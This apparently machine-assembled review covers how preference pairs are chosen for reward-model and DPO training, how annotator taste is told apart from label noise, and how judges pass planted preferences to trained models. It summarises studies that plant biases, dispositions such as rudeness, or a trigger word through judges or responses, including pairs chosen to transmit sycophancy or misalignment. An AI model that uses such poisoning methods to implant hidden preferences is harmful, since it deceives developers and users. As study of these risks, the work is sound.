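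In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result using HH-RLHF, a dataset of response pairs labelled by humans. They trained a first reward model on all their training pairs and used it to measure the gap in each pair. They then trained new reward models on only the pairs with the widest gaps, and used each one to train a language model by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the language models' answers with the responses the human annotators had chosen.

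| Starting model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (widest 40%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (widest 60%) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (widest 50%) |

These figures are for the best of several cut-offs on 512 test prompts, so they probably overstate the filter's benefit a little. The same filter also helped when Lin and colleagues trained a language model directly with DPO, raising the win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%.

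In human data, a wide gap seems to indicate a reliable label. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label 512 of the pairs 12 times each. It gave the same verdict every time for more than half of the pairs in the widest-gap fifth, but for fewer than 40% of those in the narrowest-gap fifth. Dropping the narrow-gap pairs therefore removes many labels that are nearly random.

Oddly, though, the new reward models agreed with held-out human labels only about as often as reward models trained on random subsets. They differed mainly in giving wider gaps. With a fixed penalty, wider gaps make reinforcement learning change the language model more, so part of the gain may come from stronger training rather than more accurate modeling of what people prefer. Win rates fell when the researchers filtered out more than about half the pairs, which they suggest may be because the reward model had learned an oversimplified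 preference.

Noisy labels can't fully explain why pairs with wide gaps work better. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assumed access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. They trained reward models, and language models with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Wide gaps worked better in all three settings, especially for smaller models, and the widest-gap 20% of the data often matched or beat the full dataset. The advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. Like the experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, though, these measure how efficiently a model learns a given ranking, not whether other judges would share it.

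Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that difficult pairs exceed the capacity of the model being trained. They measured difficulty by validation loss instead of by gap. Their DPO experiments, across four models and two datasets, gave better results without the difficult pairs. Putting the easy pairs in order of difficulty made little further difference. The difficult pairs did more harm in the dataset with known labelling errors, so bad labels and limited capacity may both contribute to the harm.

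Other DPO studies disagree about which gaps are best. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that models trained on subsets of 5,000 pairs learned faster and scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 when the gaps were wider. *Less is More* (2025) also favours wide gaps, and combines several measures of the gap to offset the noise in any one reward model. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. But it measures the gap by a DPO-trained model's own probabilities, so a small gap may mean that the model hasn't yet learned the difference, even if any judge could see it.

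### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as wide. Lin et al. and Wibisono et al. selected from existing pairs. If both responses in a pair are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the widest half of pairs has an average gap of about 1.8 standard deviations, and the widest fifth about 2.5. The highest and lowest of 200 responses are about 5.5 standard deviations apart. Real datasets won't match these figures exactly, but many of the "wide" gaps in the filtering studies would probably count as moderate in the 21-pairing experiment.

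This doesn't reconcile all the results, because Pace and colleagues saw no decline even though the best and worst of 64 summaries are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on the same assumption. The studies also differ in the scorer, the pool of responses and the model in training, and these differences might matter.

The results don't seem to depend much on the choice of scorer. When He and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the scorer, moderate gaps and high scores again worked best. The recipe Xiao and colleagues finally recommended, which pairs the best of all the responses with the worst of five, gave similar results with ArmoRM and a Skywork reward model, though they didn't repeat the full set of pairings with Skywork.

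Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of the pool and the model in training in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses from 30 open models, had one language model judge them, and built a dataset with each of several selection methods. They trained a reward model and a DPO model on each dataset, starting from the same Tulu model that He and colleagues used. The table shows gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the reward-model column shows accuracy on RewardBench 2.

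| How the pair arose | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four against a random other | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Highest against lowest of 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Widest plausible gap, by a predicted score | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Two strong responses (MaxMinLCB) | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Large Qwen model against small Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Extreme pairs did well here, even though the responses, like those in *AIR*, came from many models of very different quality. A mixed pool is therefore not enough to make wide gaps harmful. The results may differ because the best of 30 responses is nearly always good, whereas He and colleagues didn't control the chosen response's score when they compared gaps. Melikidze and colleagues found that extreme pairs beat random ones, but they didn't test moderate gaps as such, so their results don't show whether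 extreme pairs beat moderate ones.

The kind of model being trained clearly matters for some recipes. Always preferring a large Qwen model's response to a small one's gave the best DPO model and by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor result to the lack of variety in such data. If the chosen response always comes from the same model, a reward model can also fit the labels by learning to recognise that model's style. Extreme pairs beat random pairs in both columns, so the kind of model made less difference for them. Lin and colleagues also found that wide gaps helped both kinds of model, as did Wibisono and colleagues.

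Overall, the results are fairly consistent with the idea that a useful pair has a good chosen response and a clearly worse rejected one. Making the rejected response even worse seems to add little, and in some pools it does harm. Pairs of two strong responses did poorly, which suggests that a good chosen response is not enough without a visible gap. *AIR* may not fit this explanation, because its narrow gaps did nearly as well as its moderate ones. The effect of model size is also largely untested, because most of these studies trained models with two to eleven billion parameters.

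### Who graded the models

These experiments measured performance and were not designed to find out whose taste a model learned. A language model often did the grading, so learning any taste that the grader shared with the scorer would count as an improvement.

The results by benchmark give some reason for concern. In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, highest-against-lowest pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.289, while random pairs raised it by 0.077. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, which have known answers, the gains were 0.022 for highest-against-lowest pairs and 0.024 for random pairs. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, highest-against-lowest pairs lowered the score by 0.016, while random pairs raised it by 0.028.

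The results from Xiao and colleagues are similar. As the pool from which each chosen response was picked grew from 5 to 200 responses, win rates generally improved, but the GSM8K score rose only from 76.9% to 77.3%, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 40.6% to 39.7%.

This pattern would fit models learning to please judges, but it could also arise if preference training makes open-ended answers clearer and more helpful, which a mathematics test can't detect. Not all the evidence points towards style. In the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, extreme pairs raised TruthfulQA scores by 0.150, compared with 0.056 for random pairs.

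Lin and colleagues came closest to looking for learned biases. They tested their reward models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for preferences about personality and AI risk. Overall, the reward models trained on wide gaps showed somewhat less of the unwanted behaviour than those trained on random subsets, though the results varied a lot with the share of data kept. These tests cover general biases, so a reward model could pass them all despite having learned a preference peculiar to HH-RLHF's annotators.

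To measure leakage directly, an experimenter would need to know a preference that only the judge has, and then check whether the trained model has it too.

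## Telling an annotator's taste from random error

Before testing whether a trained model has learned its judge's taste, an experimenter has to establish that the judge has a distinctive taste. Disagreement between annotators is not enough to show this, because it can come from chance as well as taste. Saravanan and colleagues worked out how to use repeat labels to separate the two.

### Why more labels don't help

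Suppose many people each compare the same two poems once, anonymously. A vote for poem A counts as +1 and a vote for poem B as −1. Each annotator's *m* is the average vote they would give if they judged the pair many times. Someone who always picks A has an *m* of 1, and someone who guesses has an *m* of 0.

Two numbers then describe the population. The mean of *m* across annotators, μ, is the overall preference. The variance of *m* across annotators, τ, measures their persistent disagreement. It is zero if everyone has the same *m*, even if their individual votes are erratic.

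Anonymous labels reveal only μ, because a randomly drawn annotator votes for A with probability (1 + μ)/2, whatever mix of people produced that average. A 70–30 split means that μ is 0.4, but τ could be anywhere from 0, if everyone picks A 70% of the time, to 0.84, if 70% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. Another 10,000 anonymous labels would make the estimate of μ more precise but would not narrow the range for τ.

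### Asking the same annotator twice

Repeat labels solve the problem because a stable taste makes an annotator's two votes resemble each other. The product of two votes is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so

chance of disagreement = (1 − average product) / 2

If the votes come from two different annotators, they are independent and each averages μ, so the average product is μ². If both come from one annotator, the average product is *m*² for that person. Averaged over everyone, this is μ² + τ, because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Therefore:

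- disagreement between different annotators = (1 − μ²) / 2
- disagreement of one annotator with themselves = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2
- the first minus the second = τ / 2

The table applies this to three populations that all split 50–50. In the first, half the annotators always choose the rhyming couplets and half always choose the looser poem. In the second, everyone guesses. In the third, the annotators again form two camps, but they choose their camp's poem only 80% of the time.

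| Population | Two annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with themselves | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consistent camps | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| Everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two wavering camps | 50% | 32% | 0.36 |

A reward model trained on a large sample from any of these populations would give the two poems equal scores. That is reasonable for the guessers, who have no preference to learn, but it doesn't match the preference of anyone in the two consistent camps.

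A developer with only one judge can run only half of this test. Having the judge label the same pairs again shows how often its labels change, but its taste shows up only as disagreement with another judge's labels on those pairs.

### What repeat labels can't settle

The identity assumes that annotators' preferences are stable and that each annotator's two answers are independent apart from reflecting the same taste. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more consistent than they are, which inflates τ. If annotators' preferences shift between sessions, τ will be too low. A longer interval between sessions reduces the effect of memory but probably gives preferences more time to shift.

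Saravanan and colleagues assume that annotators who see no difference between two responses, but must choose one, pick either with equal probability. Repeat labels can't distinguish these annotators from those with a weak, fluctuating preference, since both disagree with themselves half the time. Letting annotators abstain would reveal which ones see no difference. If some annotators instead always pick the left-hand response when unsure, and others the right-hand one, their habits will look like taste unless the order of the responses changes between sessions.

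A positive τ also doesn't show why annotators differ. They may have different values, or they may have understood the instructions differently. The second kind of disagreement is just as stable, but a developer could remove it by writing clearer instructions.

Measuring τ for a single pair takes many labels. Even with 100 annotators who each answer twice, the average product of their two answers has a standard error of up to 0.1. The usual shortcut of squaring an estimate of μ from anonymous votes also makes τ too low on average, by 0.1 for an evenly split pair with ten votes. Pooling many pairs should be more practical. The identity also holds for averages, so a developer could collect two labels from one annotator and one from another on each of 1,000 pairs. This would measure the dataset's average τ fairly well, but wouldn't show which pairs people genuinely disagree about.

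Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated labels, and the studies below weren't designed to apply it. Most of these studies measured only one of the two kinds of disagreement.

### How agreement changes with the gap

*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge, GPT-5.4, with human annotators. AI agents rebuilt 1,000 figures from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides, and GPT-5.4 scored each slide out of 100. The annotators saw the original figure and two anonymous reconstructions, and chose the better reconstruction. The table shows how often they chose the slide that GPT-5.4 had scored higher, across 2,990 comparisons in which they expressed a preference.

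| Gap between the judge's scores | One scoring run | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 points | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 points | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 points or more | 87.0% | 90.9% |

When the score gap was under two points, the judge agreed with the humans in 46.7% of 306 comparisons, which is within sampling error of chance. This is unsurprising, since a single slide's score varied by about three points from run to run.

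These figures reflect both taste and random error. Averaging three runs cancels some of the judge's random error, which probably explains why agreement rose by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although each row then contains a slightly different set of comparisons. The remaining disagreement could come from the judge's taste, the humans' tastes or the humans' own errors. Two human annotators agreed with each other only 59% of the time, and nobody asked them to repeat their choices. Agreement also rose with the gap in the quality-plus-taste model, where taste's share of the gap stayed constant, so the same pattern here does not show that taste matters less on wide-gap pairs.

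At least one difference between the judge and the human annotators does look stable. Some agents used a specialised toolkit that removed nearly all the native connectors, the lines that PowerPoint keeps attached to boxes when a user moves them. The judge penalised this because its instructions reserved 25 of the 100 points for editability. The annotators mostly went by appearance, and they preferred the toolkit's slides in four of the five setups that Fan and colleagues tested, including two in which the judge ranked those slides lower. More scoring runs wouldn't remove this disagreement, because the judge and the annotators give editability different weight.

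*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measures instability more cleanly. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one response in each pair drawing on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had originally called it "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

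Both figures measure only instability, because they compare people with themselves. They also understate the reliability of a single label, since either of the two answers may be the unusual one. If each answer is independent and ties are ignored, 73.9% self-agreement means a person gives their usual answer about 85% of the time, and 58.6% means about 71%. With so few comparisons, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

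The researchers therefore trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences. If the pattern is real, this removes some random error, but it doesn't filter out taste, because a person can strongly prefer a response for reasons nobody else shares. Each participant judged responses to their own queries, so there was no second annotator to compare them with.

### Judges that change their verdicts

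Language-model judges are also inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each choose the better response in 29 pairs, 50 times per pair, with the order of the responses randomized. The flip rate is the share of a judge's 50 verdicts on a pair that differ from the most common one.

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but it varied widely between pairs. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge, eight of the 29 pairs had flip rates above 20%. The highest was 56%; rates above 50% are possible because the judges could also declare a tie. Because the order of the responses varied, the flips reflect some preference for whichever response came first or second, as well as random sampling.

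These were nearly all narrow-gap pairs. When the judges scored the responses separately, the average gap was 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that asking for a winner can exaggerate differences that barely exist. That explanation fits the pairs with high flip rates, but on many others the judge chose the same winner almost every time. In those cases, the judge may have noticed a small difference in quality that the separate scores missed, or may have had a consistent taste. So even when the scores are close, the label may not be mostly chance.

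Flip rates measure instability, while comparing the two judges' majority verdicts gives evidence of taste. Taking the most common of 50 verdicts removes most of the random error, yet the judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs (76%). In three of the other seven, GPT-4.1-mini declared a tie while GPT-4o-mini picked a winner. Some of the disagreements may be close calls that 50 votes don't settle, and 29 pairs is a small sample, but a large part of the difference between the judges is probably stable.

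Lowering the judges' temperature and taking repeated votes both make labels more consistent, but neither removes the judge's taste. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness in a model's output, cut the average flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan estimates that a majority of 11 votes matches the majority of 50 about 95% of the time on average.

### Different weights on the same attributes

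In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what any stable tastes consist of by separating what a judge notices about two responses from how much each difference counts. They collected 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets and had 21 judges choose the better response in each. The judges also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy, one attribute at a time.

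Two judges chose the same winner 74.0% of the time on average. They agreed much more often about individual attributes. Among the 19 judges with reasonably consistent attribute comparisons, two judges agreed about attributes 91.9% of the time when they had chosen the same winner and 85.9% of the time when they had chosen different ones. For one pair of home-workout plans, eight judges preferred plan A and 11 preferred plan B. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found A more insightful, so a judge's choice would depend on which of the two attributes it cares about more.

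Cao and colleagues estimated these priorities by fitting a logistic regression for each judge, which predicts the judge's choice of winner from its attribute comparisons. The weight on each attribute measures how strongly that attribute is associated with winning. The weights describe the judge's behaviour and not necessarily its internal reasoning.

The researchers then compared each judge with itself and with the others, much as the repeat-label test does with annotators. When they estimated a judge's weights separately from two halves of the data, the reliability was between 0.91 and 0.99. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. Simulated judges with identical priorities had a correlation of 0.94, so estimation error explains only a small part of the difference. When the researchers fitted all the judges' weights to the same majority view of the attributes,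 the correlation was 0.58, so the judges weren't just reading the responses differently. They also had different priorities. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

This is good evidence that judges have stable and different priorities. It is weaker evidence that they mostly agree about the responses' attributes. Cao and colleagues counted an attribute comparison only if the judge gave the same answer with the responses in both orders, which filtered out much of the random error. They did not filter the overall choice, which each judge made only once. Without the filter, agreement on attributes was 76.5%, almost the same as agreement on the overall choice.

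Agreement was also lower on some of the attributes that matter most. Among all 21 judges, those that chose different winners agreed only 64.2% of the time about which response was more factually accurate and 66.0% about which had the more correct final answer. In another test, the researchers replaced each judge's attribute comparisons with another judge's but kept the judge's own weights. The accuracy of the predicted choices fell from 82.2% to 73.9%. Replacing the weights instead lowered it only to 79.9%. The two replacements aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that judges disagree because they read the responses differently as well as because they have different priorities.

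The weights help explain why agreement depends on the pair. If one response is better on nearly every attribute, judges with quite different priorities will choose the same winner. Their priorities matter most when each response has its own strengths, as with the workout plans. When two judges agreed on every attribute they had both judged consistently, and there were at least 20 such attributes, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Some of those differences must be due to chance, but there is no way to tell how many without repeated choices.

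### Preferences about citations

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) measured a few specific tastes in more detail. They used 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions from SciArena, a dataset in which researchers had chosen the better answer, and had four open models judge each pair in both orders. They estimated how each property of an answer was associated with its chance of winning, holding the other properties constant.

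The table shows how many percentage points that chance changes when an answer's lead over the other answer in a property grows by one standard deviation. Brackets mark effects that can't be distinguished from zero. Citation diversity is higher when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources.

| Property | Humans | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
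| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Longer answer | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
| More unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

Skywork's bias against citations is the clearest idiosyncrasy. A difference in citations that would lower an answer's chance of winning from 50% to roughly 37% with Skywork would barely change it with Gemma or Qwen. Skywork is also the only one of the four trained specifically to evaluate responses, which may explain why it shows no preference for length.

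The preference for longer answers is harder to classify. Llama, Gemma and Qwen share it, so a developer who compared only these three judges would take it for a shared standard of quality. Comparing them with the human researchers shows that it is the judges' taste. Checking one judge against another can therefore miss a bias that both have. Methods that keep only the labels on which several judges agree have the same limitation.

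The judges' verdicts were fairly stable, with between 97% and 99% unchanged when Hou and colleagues told them not to let length influence their evaluation. The effects in the table are still correlations, so a judge may be responding to something else that tends to accompany citations or length. The humans could also open the cited sources, while the judges saw only the text of the answers.

Such estimates can depend heavily on the pairs, as results from a second dataset show. In 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, human annotators penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, by 10.1 points per standard deviation, while the judges showed no comparable effect. But the humans also favoured longer answers by 21.4 points, although annotators had shown no clear preference for length on SciArena. Every pair compared an answer from GPT-4.1-mini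 with one from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the apparent preference for length may partly reflect other differences between the two models.

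## An experiment with judges that were given a preference

An experimenter who gives a judge a preference knows what it is without having to infer it from the judge's labels. The most direct way to test pair selection would be to give a judge a preference, train one reward model on the judge's extreme pairs and another on its mid-range pairs, and measure how much of the preference each model learned. A limited literature search found no such experiment.

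Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, carried out part of this experiment. They gave judges a favourite animal and had them score lists of invented words or numbers written by another language model, the student. The student learned only from these scores, yet in many cases its own preference shifted slightly towards the judge's animal. Kim and Choi didn't use a separate reward model or select pairs. But they measured the planted preference's small share of the judge's scoring, which lets us estimate how selecting pairs would affect it.

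### How the experiment worked

The students were two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Each judge was a copy of its student's starting model. Kim and Choi gave some judges a preference for an animal through a system prompt, a standing instruction that began, for example, "You love elephants." They fine-tuned the others on 400 examples that expressed the preference.

The student wrote either a list of made-up words or a list of numbers such as 3.14. The rules banned the animals' names, and any list that broke the rules got the lowest score in its group. The judge's score for a list was the logarithm of the probability that the judge would have written the same list. Most developers instead ask a judge for a mark or a verdict.

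The training method was GRPO, which compares a student's attempts with one another. The student wrote eight lists for each prompt, and the judge scored all eight. Training then used each list's relative score:

relative score = (judge's score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training made lists with a positive relative score more likely and the others less likely. A judge's favourite animal could therefore affect the student only by changing some lists' scores relative to the others in their group. Each run lasted 80 steps, with 32 prompts per step.

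Training also changes students in ways unrelated to animals, such as teaching them the required format. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs, with the same starting weights and the same prompts. One student's judge might be given a preference for sloths and the other's a preference for lemurs. They measured each student's margin before and after training. The margin is the log-probability of answering "sloth" minus that of answering "lemur", averaged over 40 test items. Transfer, written S, is half the difference between the two students' changes in margin.

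The Llama students that wrote numbers for prompted judges show why the pairing matters. In the first eight pairs, the margin for sloths fell by an average of 0.59 under the sloth-loving judge and 0.77 under the lemur-loving judge. The student with the sloth-loving judge therefore moved towards sloths relative to the other student, with an S of 0.09. Without that comparison, the fall of 0.59 would suggest that the judge had made the student like sloths less.

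### Small but repeated effects

Two students, two ways of giving the judge its animal, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals make 48 combinations, which Kim and Choi call cells. They excluded two before any judging because only 29% of the student's initial lists followed the rules. Each of the other 46 had between 8 and 28 pairs of students.

Seventeen cells showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about one in twenty such findings should be false. An eighteenth just missed the cutoff, at 5.6%. All 18 shifts were in the judge's direction, and six of them came from lists of numbers. On a simple one-sided test, 22 cells passed in the judge's direction and two against it. If there were no transfer, about two would pass in each direction by chance.

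The effects were small. A typical S of 0.035 means that the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed by about 7% between the paired students. Across the 18 cells, the difference ranged from about 2% to 18%. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells, and the students' choice of animal shifted toward the judge's preference in only two, by about one and two percentage points. Neither shift is statistically significant after correcting for testing 12 cells.

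The word lists in one cell were meant to be meaningless, but early in training 13% to 18% of them contained words such as "squishy" or "slithery", and the slug-loving judge scored those lists higher. Without this cell, the other 17 results remain.

Kim and Choi also gave both students in a pair the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the difference between the judges. In the two cells they tested, S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004. Neither new value was distinguishable from zero, though the students changed about as much overall as before. This is expected, since identical rewards should not make two students diverge in a particular direction, but it confirms that the shift came from the difference between the judges and not from some other feature of the training or the test.

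### Where transfer can fail

Kim and Choi explain their results with an approximation for a single training step:

change in S ≈ step size × sum over all lists of (d × k)

Here d is half the difference between the two judges' relative scores for a list. The other term, k, measures how much more likely the list becomes when the student's weights move towards the first animal. If the lists with a high d also tend to have a high k, rewarding them moves the student towards that animal. Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour, and it can fail at any of them.

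Emission means that the planted preference affects the judge's scores. To test for it, Kim and Choi checked whether judges with different animals disagreed more than judges with the same animal but different prompts or fine-tuning runs. The judges with different animals disagreed more in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges of made-up words tended to favour words that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges of numbers slightly preferred larger or smaller numbers depending on which animal the prompt named, but this preference was unrelated to the animal's real size.

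A judge told to hate an animal had much the same preferences among numbers as one told to love it. Across twelve animals, the correlation between the two sets of preferences was 0.86 for Llama and 0.75 for Qwen. Much of what the prompted judges passed on was therefore probably a side effect of the animal's name appearing in the prompt. This makes the experiment a less realistic model of a judge that simply likes rhyme, for example.

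Absorption depends on whether the lists the judge favours move the student towards the animal. Kim and Choi measure absorption as the correlation between d and k before training. In one cell, it was −0.42, so the lists the elephant-loving judge favoured pushed the student towards tigers. The estimated transfer was also negative, though not significantly. Across 35 cells, absorption averaged over several versions of each judge had a correlation of 0.49 with final transfer.

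The transfer stage accumulates these small pushes over 80 steps. The student's lists change during training, and the relationship between d and k can weaken or reverse. The cell with the highest initial absorption, 0.42, ended with an S of 0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A shift in the margin doesn't necessarily change what the student says, so the final stage is behaviour. One group of students shifted towards sloths about twice as much as another shifted towards warblers, yet only the warbler group changed its sampled answers. The warbler group's shift extended to the capitalised singular "Warbler", the form that would begin a direct answer, while the sloth group's shift didn't extend to "Sloth".

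Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any cell when they replaced each judge with one from the other model family. Larger judges, with eight billion parameters, also produced no established transfer in eight cells where the student's own model had, even when they came from the student's family. The animals still affected these judges' scores, but the judges favoured different lists, so the process seems to fail at absorption. Averaged over all 46 cells, S was 0.002 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005) with judges from the other family and 0.016 with the student's own model. A small effect may remain with judges from the other family, but it is probably less than a third as large as with the student's own model. By contrast, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO on existing preference pairs, selected to transmit sycophancy or misalignment, also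 shifted unrelated models.

### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with dispositions that a developer might not want. They prompted judges to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and paired them with judges that loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only made-up words or numbers. The experiment had 12 cells, each with 40 pairs of students. The test questions were about the students' own manner.

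Transfer was established in seven cells at some point during training and in six at the end, four towards the judge's disposition and two away from it. Some Qwen students became more likely to describe themselves as rude or harsh, but the choices implied by their answer probabilities moved by at most one percentage point. A student's description of itself also may not match how it treats users.

Absorption, measured before training, partly predicted these results. The three cells with the weakest absorption showed no transfer at any step. In the other nine, the students had begun to move in the predicted direction by step 8. The correlation between absorption and transfer later weakened, falling to 0.14 by the end of training.

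Knowing which model was the student would have predicted transfer about as well, since all six Qwen cells showed transfer at some step and only one of the six Llama cells did. In the animal experiment, a rule based on absorption correctly predicted whether transfer would be established for 57% of cells, while predicting "no transfer" every time would have been right for 61%. These measurements may help a developer notice that a judge will initially push a student in an unwanted direction, but developers can't yet use them to predict where the student will end up.

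### What pair selection does to a small preference

The part of the scores that depended on which animal the judge preferred made up only 0.4–4% of the judges' total effect. The rest was common to both judges and largely reflected how probable each list was in general. GRPO learns from all eight attempts, while a preference dataset usually keeps only two and records which one scored higher. How strongly would the planted preference show up in such a dataset?

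Recording only the order of the scores would probably not remove it. In two cells, Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores with evenly spaced ranks, which keep the order but discard the size of the gaps. S fell from 0.073 to 0.060 in one cell and rose from 0.089 to 0.095 in the other, and neither change was significant.

Kim and Choi didn't vary which two responses they kept, so the effect of that choice is harder to assess. The earlier quality-plus-taste model gives a rough estimate if quality means everything the judges share and the planted preference accounts for 0.4–4% of the variance in scores. The table applies the model to eight responses ranked by the judge's own score. Gaps are in standard deviations of that score, and each range runs from the result for a 0.4% share to the result for a 4% share.

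| Responses in the pair | Average gap | Labels that would reverse without the preference | Pairs whose chosen response better suits the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest | 2.8 | almost none | 55–66% |
| Two at random | 1.1 | 2–6% | 52–56% |
| Fourth and fifth | 0.3 | 9–22% | 51–52% |

The preference again accounts for the same average share of the gap in every row. But the gap between the highest and lowest responses is about nine times as wide as the gap between the middle two, so the highest and lowest also differ about nine times as much in how well they suit the preference. The preference determines many more labels in the mid-range pairs, but the two responses in those pairs suit it almost equally well.

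It isn't obvious which kind of pair a reward model would learn more of the preference from. As with the stronger taste in the earlier example, responses in the extreme pairs differ more in what the judge prefers, but a reward model could fit almost all the labels on those pairs without learning the preference. A real judge's random errors would also decide many of the mid-range labels, making the preference harder to learn from them.

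Selection can also make a tiny preference account for most of the score gap between paired responses. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found earlier, in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, that labels chosen to stress a judge's bias generally shifted the student, while ordinary verdicts from a judge that had only been prompted had little effect. They subtracted a neutral judge's score from the biased judge's score for each of five responses, then picked the highest and lowest. The subtraction cancels most of what the two judges share, so the pairs were extreme in bias rather than quality. Like Kim and Choi, they trained language models and no separate reward model.

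### A reward model trained on extreme pairs

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, did train a reward model on extreme pairs, but they planted the unwanted property in the responses instead of the judge. They first trained a language model so that, for prompts containing the words "can you", about half its responses were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were worse and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. For each prompt, they used the highest-ranked response as the chosen one and the lowest-ranked as the rejected one.

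In 41% of the pairs, only the chosen response mentioned "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Human annotators who labelled responses the same way produced a similar imbalance of 36% to 1%.

The researchers then tested the reward model on 1,000 new pairs of responses that were similar in content, but only one of which mentioned "AI". It scored that response higher 77% of the time. When GPT-4.1 compared responses that differed mainly in this word, it chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model had learned to favour a word that its judge tended to mark down, because the word so often came with better answers in the training pairs.

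The effect depended on this link with quality. Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with responses that were only slightly better when they mentioned "AI". Choosing the response with the highest reward out of 16 then raised the share that mentioned "AI" from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds of response were about equally good, the share didn't rise. A judge's liking for rhyme could enter a reward model in the same way if the wittier poems also tended to rhyme.

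Hahm and colleagues paired only the highest-ranked responses with the lowest-ranked, so they couldn't test whether mid-range pairs would have taught the reward model less about the word "AI". Middle-ranked responses would probably differ less in quality, and so less consistently in whether they mentioned "AI". However, a few extreme pairs may be enough to cause the problem. In another experiment, the researchers replaced 5% of ordinary HH-RLHF data with pairs in which only the chosen response mentioned "AI". Selecting responses with the resulting reward model increased the use of the word about as much as in the original experiment.

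## What reward models memorise from human annotators

Hahm and colleagues could look for the word "AI" because they had planted it, but nobody knows in advance what a reward model will learn from ordinary human data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on real annotators' choices and looked for the preference pairs that the models could predict only after training on them.

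### Counterfactual memorisation

A reward model can predict some labels without having seen them, such as a choice of a finished poem over one that breaks off halfway. It gets others right only if they were in its training data. Counterfactual memorisation measures the difference:

memorisation = average probability of the annotator's choice with the pair in training − the same average with the pair held out

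The probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry formula. To get both averages, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. The table gives invented numbers for three choices between goldfish poems.

| Annotator's choice | In training | Held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
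| A finished poem over a broken-off one | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| The looser poem over the couplets | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| One of two nearly identical poems | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

The first and last rows have similar memorisation because the reward model can predict the first choice without help and never learns the last one. The researchers therefore also analysed the two averages separately.

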